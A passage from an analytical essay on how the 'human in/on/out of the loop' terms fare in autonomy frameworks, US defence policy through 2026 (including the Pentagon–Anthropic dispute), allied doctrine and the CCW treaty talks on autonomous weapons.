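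The fifth assumption, that higher levels are better, leads people to treat a scale as a development plan. Takeover experiments count against it, since more automation generally improved routine work but left people worse at coping with failures. Lower levels are not always better either. The Board thought the military was making too little use of automatic landing, and a fighter pilot who has lost consciousness needs a computer that can act without the pilot's approval.

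### A wider view of the loop

Other critics accept the idea of a loop but think people define it too narrowly. In the law journal article *Understanding "the Loop"*, Marra and McNeil (2013) start from Boyd's OODA cycle. They find "in the loop" and "out of the loop" too simple because a machine goes through the cycle dozens or even thousands of times in a mission, and each cycle may concern a different task. As in the four-stage model, a machine's independence can also differ from one stage to the next.

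One example is a robot that finds a boulder in its path. It might steer around the boulder by itself, ask permission first, or go ahead unless its operator objects. One way to judge its autonomy is by how often it needs the operator, how well it copes with unfamiliar surroundings and how freely it can change its plan. The robot might normally try only manoeuvres with at least a 90 percent chance of success. A more assertive version might accept an 80 percent chance when it is stuck, and jump over the boulder. That doubles the risk of failure from 10 to 20 percent without changing the operator's role.

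Marra and McNeil want regulators to write rules for particular stages and tasks. For instance, a drone could fly through empty air without permission, but would have to observe for longer, or with more sensors, if children might be near its target. They acknowledge that the stages overlap, so such rules could not separate them perfectly. A person who controls only the decision stage also depends on the machine's observations and its interpretation of them. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that AI cannot reliably replace people in making sense of a strategic situation, so human involvement will become more important as the technology spreads.

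Ekelhof, a legal researcher who studied military targeting, widens the loop much further. *Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes an F-16 pilot who attacks a military compound with satellite-guided bombs on a cloudy, rainy night. Other people have already identified the compound, checked the legal position, estimated the risk to civilians and chosen the bombs. The pilot flies within range, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates, and the pilot probably never sees the target.

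This pilot is in the loop by the silence test, since the bomb stays on the aircraft if the pilot does nothing. But the campaign group Article 36 argues that pressing a button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not real human control. Ekelhof replies that control over an attack is distributed among many people, so it may be better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the important decisions than whether one pilot does.

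*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) bases this view on NATO doctrine, military exercises and talks with more than 50 practitioners. NATO's targeting process has six phases: setting objectives, developing targets, matching weapons to them, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. The second phase alone involves analysing, vetting, validating, nominating and prioritising targets. By one estimate Ekelhof cites, intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. She therefore thinks the debate should be about autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons.

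### Whether the wider loop rescues human control

The wider view can justify weapons that nobody supervises in flight. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that such weapons could be lawful in many situations if the military followed steps like NATO's and people still made the critical decisions about when and how to use them. CNA (2018), an American defence research organisation, also supports the wider view, because its analysis of recent military operations suggests that controlling only the final trigger pull would not protect civilians adequately. It recommends safeguards throughout targeting, policy and testing.

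An early decision gives more protection the longer its facts stay true. If the chance of an important change is *q* in each period, the chance that the original assessment still holds after *n* periods is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. For a military compound with a 0.1 percent chance of change per hour, an assessment made 12 hours before the attack has about a 99 percent chance of still holding. For a truck with a 5 percent chance of change per minute, the chance is about 36 percent after 20 minutes. The F-16 pilot's colleagues can therefore do much of the pilot's thinking in advance, but they could not do the same for a drone that hunts trucks.

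The wider loop can also make it harder to say who was responsible. If one officer validated the target, another chose the weapon and a third launched it, each can reasonably say that someone else should have caught a mistake. Several checks may be no better than one if each person trusts the previous person's check, as with the approval stages in the Lavender dispute.

The early stages are also becoming more automated. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of targets before a conflict, and the American Maven Smart System, software that can automate parts of targeting. RUSI cautions that a seamless connection between every sensor, commander and weapon remains mostly a vision. But an army can't defend an unsupervised weapon by pointing to human decisions at earlier stages if computers are taking over those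 decisions too.

The wider loop therefore keeps people in control only where they make specific decisions that still apply when the weapon strikes. If general objectives and a list of permitted target types also count, almost any weapon has a human in the loop, including a minefield that a general has approved. Ekelhof does not take the argument that far. She thinks new technology could increase people's control by giving them a better picture of the situation, but could also cause an unacceptable loss of control if militaries introduce it carelessly.

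### The case for keeping levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published an exchange about whether levels of automation were worth keeping. David Kaber, who had built one of the scales with Mica Endsley, opened the exchange by questioning the assumptions behind such frameworks. He thought they were more useful for describing automation than for predicting how people would perform with it, and he wanted more precise models.

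Endsley answered that the level of automation is still a central design choice, since someone has to decide how much of a job the machine will do. Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model, defended stages and levels as a useful simplification. Jamieson and Skraaning were much more willing to discard them.

Endsley and Wickens have the better argument on comparing designs for one task. The 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens helped to write, is evidence that ranking degrees of automation can be informative when people are doing the same task. But it doesn't show that level 6 for a submarine resembles level 6 for a delivery robot, and the critics have the better argument on comparing different vehicles.

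Buyers also need a common basis for comparing bids. An official can't choose sensibly between three shipyards' bids if each is a long description that divides the boat's functions differently. Replacing the word "level" with "autonomy" wouldn't help, since CNA (2017) found that the meaning of "autonomy", though it seems obvious, was still unsettled five years after the Board's report. A requirement such as "waits for approval before firing" is much clearer.

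Putting the boat in a category can't make it safe, but it gives testers a specific failure to look for, which is firing without approval. They can test for this by withholding approval. If the boat doesn't fire in any of 100 independent trials, they can be about 95 percent confident that it would fire without approval in fewer than 3 percent of similar cases. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

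Lawmakers need a rule that people can apply without studying the whole design. Although Marra and McNeil criticise the loop terms, they suggest a legal limit at Sheridan's level 5 for shooting, so that a machine could fire only with human approval. The limit works because it applies only to shooting. If it covered the entire drone, the autopilot could not correct for a gust of wind without permission.

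### Comparing the replacements

An alternative to a single level is a table of who does what for each function in each phase of the mission. A patrol boat's crew might steer it out of the harbour, supervise its steering at sea and approve every use of its weapon. Four functions in three phases need 12 entries, and adding a column for link loss makes 16. A table that size is short enough for a contract and would have shown buyers many of the changes that a single level hides. But the entries describe people's roles, so they don't show how dangerous the boat is when nobody can intervene.

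Limits on target type, area and duration address that danger directly. The number of civilian vehicles that a searching munition can expect to meet is roughly

*n = d × w × v × t*,

where *d* is the number of vehicles per square kilometre, *w* the width of the strip it can search, *v* its speed and *t* the search time. At 20 metres a second, a munition that searches a strip 500 metres wide covers 18 square kilometres in 30 minutes. With two civilian trucks per square kilometre, it meets about 36. With an independent 1 percent risk for each, the chance of attacking at least one is about 30 percent. A ten-minute limit reduces the number of trucks to 12 and the chance to about 11 percent.

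| Description | What it is good for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One level | Comparing versions of the same system | Differences between functions and phases |
| The Board's framework | Finding problems during design | A short result that buyers can compare |
| Functions by phase | Contracts, testing and investigations | How much harm the system can do |
| Limits on target type, area and duration | Reducing the risk from weapons that nobody can stop | Whether a person approves or supervises each attack |

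Limits of this kind work best alongside a description of people's roles, because a short search is still dangerous in a crowded street if nobody can call it off. Some lawyers would rather set a general standard for the people involved. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control of AI, a standard that requires people to have enough information, time and authority. This is closer to what the loop terms were supposed to protect, but "enough" is harder to test than a weapon's search time or whether the weapon waits for approval.

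## The three terms in military doctrine

Directive 3000.09, the US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, never mentions a human in, on or out of the loop.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the rule's requirement for human judgment means people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. A commander who sends a loitering munition to search a valley for radars has made such decisions, even though nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. Whether that is enough judgment depends on the circumstances. A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between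 weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the directive's wording was deliberately vague, according to Just Security. This was reasonable, because a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But outsiders cannot tell from the wording whether a weapon complies, so in practice the directive limits weapons mainly through its rules on testing and approval.

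### Testing, approval and exemptions

The Department of Defense requires realistic tests of hardware and software, including tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. If engineers change the software later, they must check that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. Developers of weapons that need senior approval must also show that they can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

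Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

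The Pentagon exempts several types of weapon from this senior review. The table applies the rules to seven examples.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only targets an operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an added mode for selecting its own targets | Yes | It has an autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | No | It defends people against objects |
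| Supervised gun that does the same for an uncrewed ship | No | A separate exemption covers uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Supervised gun that selects people as targets | Yes | The exemptions cover only objects |
| Jammer that selects and disrupts enemy radars by itself | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Loitering munition that searches for radars unsupervised | Yes | No exemption applies |

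Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment. The exemption for supervised weapons suits fast missile defences such as Phalanx and Aegis. It is harder to justify for defending uncrewed ships, because a mistaken shot could kill someone to protect property.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the expected duration and a description of the weapon. The text of the law is in the AGORA database of AI legislation, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

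The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, cyber tools or any system that is not a weapon. Software that recommends targets to a commander therefore falls outside it, even if the commander accepts every recommendation.

### The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop

These rules do not forbid a weapon with the human out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". The United States was also among the arms-producing countries that opposed binding international rules on autonomous weapons at a UN conference in November 2026, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026).

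Even people close to the subject get the directive wrong. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that an updated directive might retain "human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems", but the 2023 text contains none. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claimed that, according to the directive, people had always been in the loop whenever the military used autonomous functions. The directive doesn't say this, and it even has a category for supervised weapons that fire without needing an operator's approval.

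The belief probably persists because most American armed drones attack only after a person approves, and it is easy to mistake this practice for a rule. Just Security argues that on a natural reading of the directive, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapons. That may be true in practice, but the directive only describes how to get approval and does not list approved weapons. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons. Just Security also mentions projects that could eventually produce them, such as Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

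### The January memo

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that led to a dispute about whether he had dropped the human-judgment rule. In the memo, the Department of War (2026), a name the Pentagon has also used since September 2025, set out to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The passage on responsible AI includes the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Defense One (2026) reported that responsible AI and ethical considerations were among the "blockers" Hegseth wanted to eliminate.

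The memo itself is less explicit. Neither its list of blockers nor its later passage on responsible AI mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment. The list covers data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting and hiring, while the later passage deals with ideological "tuning" of models and suppliers' restrictions on their use. Hegseth therefore neither repeated the rule nor revoked it. A directive normally stays in force until someone replaces it, and President Trump's order five months later to update this one would have made little sense if it had already lapsed.

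The memo could still weaken the rule in practice. Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law, including the directive's senior review. The directive lets only the deputy secretary waive that review, and the memo does not explain which procedure would prevail. If the board waived a review on its own authority, Pentagon lawyers might also argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive, so the Pentagon did not have to report it to Congress.

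The memo's demand for speed also conflicts with the testing rules. Hegseth wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. This is feasible for an office chatbot, but if a weapon depended on such a model and retesting took six weeks, the Pentagon would have to miss the deadline or cut the tests short. Hegseth left little doubt that he prefers speed, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

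Compliance with the Pentagon's AI guidance was already patchy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials from different AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage or were not weapons. But the three officials' uncertainty is worrying because Directive 3000.09 also makes monitoring after deployment a condition for approving autonomous weapons. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

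### The April targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April but not published, goes further than the memo in describing a future without human approval. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

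An officer who only watches a computer start strikes and reads the results afterwards is monitoring it, but is not on the loop. The quoted passages don't specify whether the person could stop a strike in time, which matters more than whether a human or an AI initiates it.

The same document warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and acknowledges that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix adds that automation cannot replace human thinking, and that commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use.

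The phrase "may require" in the revised targeting manual is a forecast and does not approve any weapon. A new autonomous missile would still need the two senior reviews unless it was exempt or had a waiver. The wording therefore supports a more cautious conclusion than Bloomberg's, which described the revision as the most explicit sign so far that the Pentagon was focused on removing people from life-and-death decisions.

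The forecast may have more immediate consequences for software that is not a weapon. An AI system that chooses which buildings to investigate, compiles the evidence and proposes a strike begins the process that leads to the bombing. Its use does not require approval under Directive 3000.09, however, because the weapon that drops the bomb is a separate system. Just Security points to a similar gap with AI "agents" that plan and carry out several steps, and calls on the Pentagon to clarify how they should be classified.

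More automation could also prevent some mistakes. The Pentagon revised the doctrine weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The school stood beside a naval base, and NOTUS attributes the mistake to reportedly outdated data that labelled the school a military facility. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare target lists with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This check would help most when everyone approving a strike relies on the same old record.

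### The June memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an update of Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The update has to respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's policy of faster AI adoption.

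The memorandum requires AI to be "controllable" but sets no standard of human judgment. It defines controllable as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is closest to a human on the loop, but it is weaker because a correction can come after the damage, as when a commander grounds a drone model after it has hit the wrong truck. The memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon to replace "appropriate levels of human judgment" with this definition, but doing so would lower the standard considerably.

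Trump also wrote that commanders remain responsible and accountable, but that sentence refers to obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not to responsibility for a mistaken strike. He ordered a classified annex, so the public text may not contain everything that applies to weapons.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. RTVI, citing The Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive but had not produced a new version by the end of September. None seems to have appeared by early December. The lack of news is only weak evidence that no new version exists, because the April targeting doctrine stayed out of the news for about two months. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, but it doesn't have to tell the public. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best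 guide to the rules.

### "Always in the loop"

When Bloomberg asked about the new doctrine, a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". According to NDTV, the official added that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. The table lists this assurance alongside the documents.

| Text | What it provides for | Does it require a human in the loop? |
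|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | No |
| Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | Faster adoption of AI | No, it doesn't mention the question |
| Targeting doctrine, April 2026 | People initiate actions now, AI may do so later | It describes this as current practice, not a permanent rule |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Monitoring and correction | No |
| Official's statement, June 2026 | A human "always in the loop" | It claims that this already happens |

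Taken literally, the assurance seems to conflict with weapons the US military has used for decades. A Phalanx gun in automatic mode selects an incoming missile and fires at it without a person approving the shot. The official might not count the gun's older software as AI, or might regard switching on automatic mode as the critical decision. Either interpretation could make the statement true, but in a narrower sense than most readers would expect.

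The statement also describes current practice, while the doctrine is about the future. The department could keep a person in the loop for every drone strike today and still plan to stop doing so. A useful assurance would specify the function and the weapons, such as "a person approves each target before any armed drone fires", and commit the department to announcing any change.

### The dispute with Anthropic

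In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, partly over whether the military could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon's classified networks. According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company insisted that people should make the final decision to use force.

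The Pentagon's position is clearest in its policy documents. Hegseth's January memo had already called for models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use and given officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. NSPM-11 later required that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to block, degrade or materially change an AI system on which the military depends. It also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

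The argument for these demands is reasonable. Elected officials and commanders, not software suppliers, answer for military decisions. A company that could withdraw its model during an operation would also endanger the people using it. The department told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

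Anthropic's argument is about reliability, which a promise to obey the law does not address. No US law generally prohibits autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them. The company that trained a model may also know more about its failures than an officer who has just received it. Officials could reply that testing under Directive 3000.09 is meant to find such failures. That is a good reply only if the tests remain rigorous, and Hegseth had just listed testing among the things to speed up.

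The Pentagon and Anthropic may have disagreed less about current practice than about principle. If the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, Anthropic's restriction would have stopped little that the military was doing in 2026. It would have mattered for future weapons and for who decides when the technology is ready.

Anthropic's reported condition, that a human approve each strike, would also have permitted very fast targeting because it sets no minimum time for a review. American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly a thousand targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to the Washington Post account in RTVI. That is about 40 an hour, which two people could approve by spending three minutes on each target.

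The dispute moved to the courts after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By October, the company had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The case is about that designation, so it may never settle how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

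### The Senate committee's proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put the human-judgment rule into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill that the committee finished in June. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific requirements. Systems would have to:

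- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or end an operation
- have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of how they selected targets

The committee would also write the existing senior review into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But it did not set out to stop autonomous weapons, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

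NOTUS criticises the bill for not explaining what human judgment would look like. The criticism is fair for the phrase itself, but the bill's list of features is much more concrete than the directive. Read strictly, the list would require a human on the loop for every covered weapon. A munition that searches an area without a radio link could not meet that standard after launch. The Pentagon might answer that a time limit set before launch counts as a way to end the operation. The new rule would then add less than it seems to.

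Putting the rules into law would also make them harder to change. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that are not set by law, and a defence secretary can rewrite a directive without a vote. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon, was not especially worried about a new version of the directive because he expects the military to want reliable weapons, but he still favours a law that makes people central to decisions on force. Republican Senator Mike Rounds warned that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months, which is a reason to write the law around what people must be able to do rather than around particular software.

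The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it. Its rules would also need people to enforce them, and the draft relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planning team, Project Agincourt, aims for a first working version by 1 October 2027. The team planned to propose a commander to the president by 7 January.

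The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. The mission as Vincent quotes it does not mention human judgment. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons, but a headquarters that measures success by speed and cost will have little reason to slow down for reviews.

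It is also unclear how the command would fit into the approval process. Under the directive, the armed services, the Special Operations Command and the defence agencies submit weapons for senior review. Ordinary combatant commands may use the weapons only within the approved limits. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it might develop or buy weapons as well as use them. An updated directive would need to state who submits those weapons for review.

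Accounts differ on whether Congress has to approve the command. Vincent writes that it needs a new law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig argues in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the president can create it under an existing law and must notify Congress within 60 days, though its special budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation. If the firm is right, Congress's influence is greatest over those powers, and it could demand rules on human control in exchange for granting them.

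### Britain, NATO and France

Britain long defined autonomy so strictly that almost no weapon could qualify. Its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft reserved the word for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction. Harpy, which finds and attacks radars by itself, is automated rather than autonomous under that definition. The government could therefore state that it had no autonomous weapons and no plans for any, without ruling out many weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 for differing from those of other governments.

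In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". But that involvement could be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The second option allows weapons with the human out of the loop, provided that the limits are suitable.

In 2026 British officials were reportedly considering whether to relax the requirement that people choose targets. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* briefly mentions that the Financial Times had learned Britain might let AI choose them. This second-hand mention can't establish what officials proposed or that ministers agreed, but it fits the armed forces minister's remark that Britain must be able to take the human out of the loop "when required". Since the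 2022 policy already allows control through preset limits, such a change might affect ministers' assurances more than the written rules.

NATO's published AI principles, adopted in 2021, do not use the loop terms. They call for clear human responsibility, "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They leave open whether a person must approve each target, which suits an alliance whose members define autonomous weapons differently.

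France's defence ethics committee advised in 2021 against fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as able to change their own operating rules and act without commanders assessing the situation. It accepted "partially autonomous" weapons, which a commander can assign tasks such as identifying and engaging targets within set limits. In French usage, a weapon that selects and attacks a target can therefore still be only partially autonomous.

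The next table applies these texts to a Harpy-type munition that a crew launches to search an area for radars. The answers are interpretations, because none of the texts discusses this case.

| Text | Likely label | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Autonomous | Possible after senior review |
| UK doctrine, 2017 | Automated | Outside the UK's promise not to develop autonomous weapons |
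| UK policy, 2022 | No label needed | Possible if the preset limits count as enough human involvement |
| NATO principles, 2021 | No label needed | Doubtful if nobody can deactivate it in flight |
| French committee, 2021 | Partially autonomous | Possible under a commander's limits |

The human is out of the loop for target selection in every row. French and British ministers could promise never to use "fully autonomous weapons" and still buy this one, while an American official who approved it would have to call it autonomous. The Pentagon's policy therefore describes such weapons more openly than the Pentagon's public statements do, and it sets a lower threshold for the word "autonomous" than the French or the old British definition.

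### What the labels do in practice

The Pentagon's categories influence design more than the loop terms do, because they determine whether a weapon needs senior review. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to offer a capable drone as semi-autonomous, which avoids two rounds of approval. The directive partly addresses this by requiring commanders to get approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that would need review. But if the autonomous mode is only a software setting, someone has to check the settings in the field to enforce this rule.

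The labels are less useful for assigning responsibility. The April doctrine confirms that commanders answer for the lawful use of a weapon in all three categories. The categories differ in how much it is fair to expect of the operator. Someone who approves a strike after studying the evidence deserves more of the blame for a mistake than someone who had half a second to veto it. Calling both "in the loop" could shift blame onto the operator and away from the people who set the conditions or skipped the tests.

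Officials use the loop terms most freely when they want to reassure the public, and outsiders have little way to check their claims. Congress requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Those reports could show whether a human is always in the loop, but they go to the defence committees, and the law does not guarantee that anyone else will see them.

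## The three terms in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons

A government can define "autonomous weapon" to suit its own policy, but a treaty needs a definition that rival armies will accept. Diplomats have been looking for one in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 agreement restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols, each binding only the countries that accept it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the weapons they cover. Campaigners like to cite the 1995 laser protocol because governments agreed on it before armies regularly used such lasers.

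According to the UN's *Final report* (2025), the convention's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2016. Most of the experts are diplomats and government lawyers, and any member state can take part. From 2024 to 2026 the group met for 30 days under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and worked through successive versions of a draft called the rolling text.

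The members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block a decision. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would be enough to pass one. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiations on a binding ban in November 2026, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, but did not secure those negotiations.

Governments frustrated with the convention have negotiated outside it before. They agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Singapore's delegate said a treaty without the countries that build autonomous weapons would "hardly be considered effective", according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript and not an official record. The mine ban made mines harder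 to sell and to defend in public, but several of Russia's neighbours announced in 2025 that they were leaving it.

### Which weapons a treaty would cover

Under China's 2018 position paper, a lethal autonomous weapon must have five features: it is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of conditions or targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon with an off switch falls outside this definition. China could therefore call for a ban on using lethal autonomous weapons, as it did that year, without giving up any weapon a sensible military would want. In 2022 it added a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which people can suspend at any time.

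The United Kingdom's 2017 doctrine was about as narrow, since it required an autonomous system to understand higher-level intent. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead focuses on the critical functions of selecting targets and applying force to them. It classes a weapon as autonomous if it performs both without human intervention, however simple the machinery. Delegations were still revising the group's own definition in September 2025, when the ICRC suggested wording on the critical functions (Varella, 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*).

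The following table applies these definitions, and the one the expert group adopted in September 2026, to five weapons. The answers are interpretations.

| Weapon | China, 2018 | UK, 2017 | ICRC | Expert group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode, with an operator watching | No, the operator can stop it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harpy, searching an area for radars | No, it doesn't learn | No | Yes | Yes |
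| Drone that can only home in on a truck its operator selected | No | No | No | No |
| The same drone with an added mode for choosing its own targets | No, if the operator can stop it | No | Yes, in that mode | Yes, whichever mode the operator uses |
| Pressure-plate mine | No, it doesn't learn | No | Yes | Doubtful, since it hardly "identifies" anything |

On the group's last day, in den Bosch read out how members should understand the new definition, according to a UN transcript. It covers any system that "is capable of" the listed functions, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers have identified, from a category within which the weapon selects targets itself. Naming a category does not exclude a weapon from the definition.

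The Pentagon's directive draws almost the same line, so the scattering tank formation is as hard to classify under the group's definition as under the directive. However, the group's definition goes further than the Pentagon's because it depends on what a weapon can do rather than on its intended use. A manufacturer could not take a drone out of the group's definition by advertising only its semi-autonomous mode.

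This definition puts a supervised gun and an unsupervised munition in the same category. Having a human on the loop therefore does not affect whether a treaty would cover a weapon, though it could affect whether the treaty permits it.

### From the loop to meaningful human control

Human Rights Watch did much to spread the three loop terms in 2012, but it no longer relies on them. Its 2026 joint appeal with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, describes autonomous weapons as weapons that select and engage targets through sensor processing instead of human input.

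The loop terms would make poor treaty rules. A rule requiring a human in the loop for every shot would outlaw the automatic missile defences that many navies depend on, yet an army could still comply by having someone approve each shot in 20 seconds. A rule requiring a human on the loop would permit weapons whose supervisor has only half a second to object. Neither rule would limit where or how long a weapon may search.

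In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" as a better standard. In later papers, it called for predictable technology, users who understand both the weapon and the place where it will strike, time for them to judge and intervene, and someone accountable for the result. A weapon's loop category doesn't determine whether it meets this standard, because an officer who approves names from a list may have no meaningful control, while a commander who sends a munition over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may have a great deal.

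American officials have long objected that "meaningful" has no agreed definition, although their own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is hardly more exact. They argued more convincingly in a 2018 paper that what matters is whether a weapon does what its commander intends, which guided bombs do more reliably than unguided ones.

Supporters can answer that the law of armed conflict already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which armies have learned to apply. But armies had manuals, training and court cases to help them, so a new standard needs some detail of its own. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, supplied a good deal. Under the heading of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", states were to:

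- keep LAWS under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself

The "and/or" matters. Suppose a crew sends a Harpy to search 100 square kilometres of desert for one type of radar, and the Harpy destroys itself after an hour if it finds none. Nobody can call it off, yet the weapon could meet every item on the list. The draft therefore asked for human control without requiring a human in or on the loop.

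The September text uses the phrase "control and human judgment", and governments already disagree about what they accepted. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. Italy noted that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Turkey had stated for the record that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods.

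### Two tiers of rules

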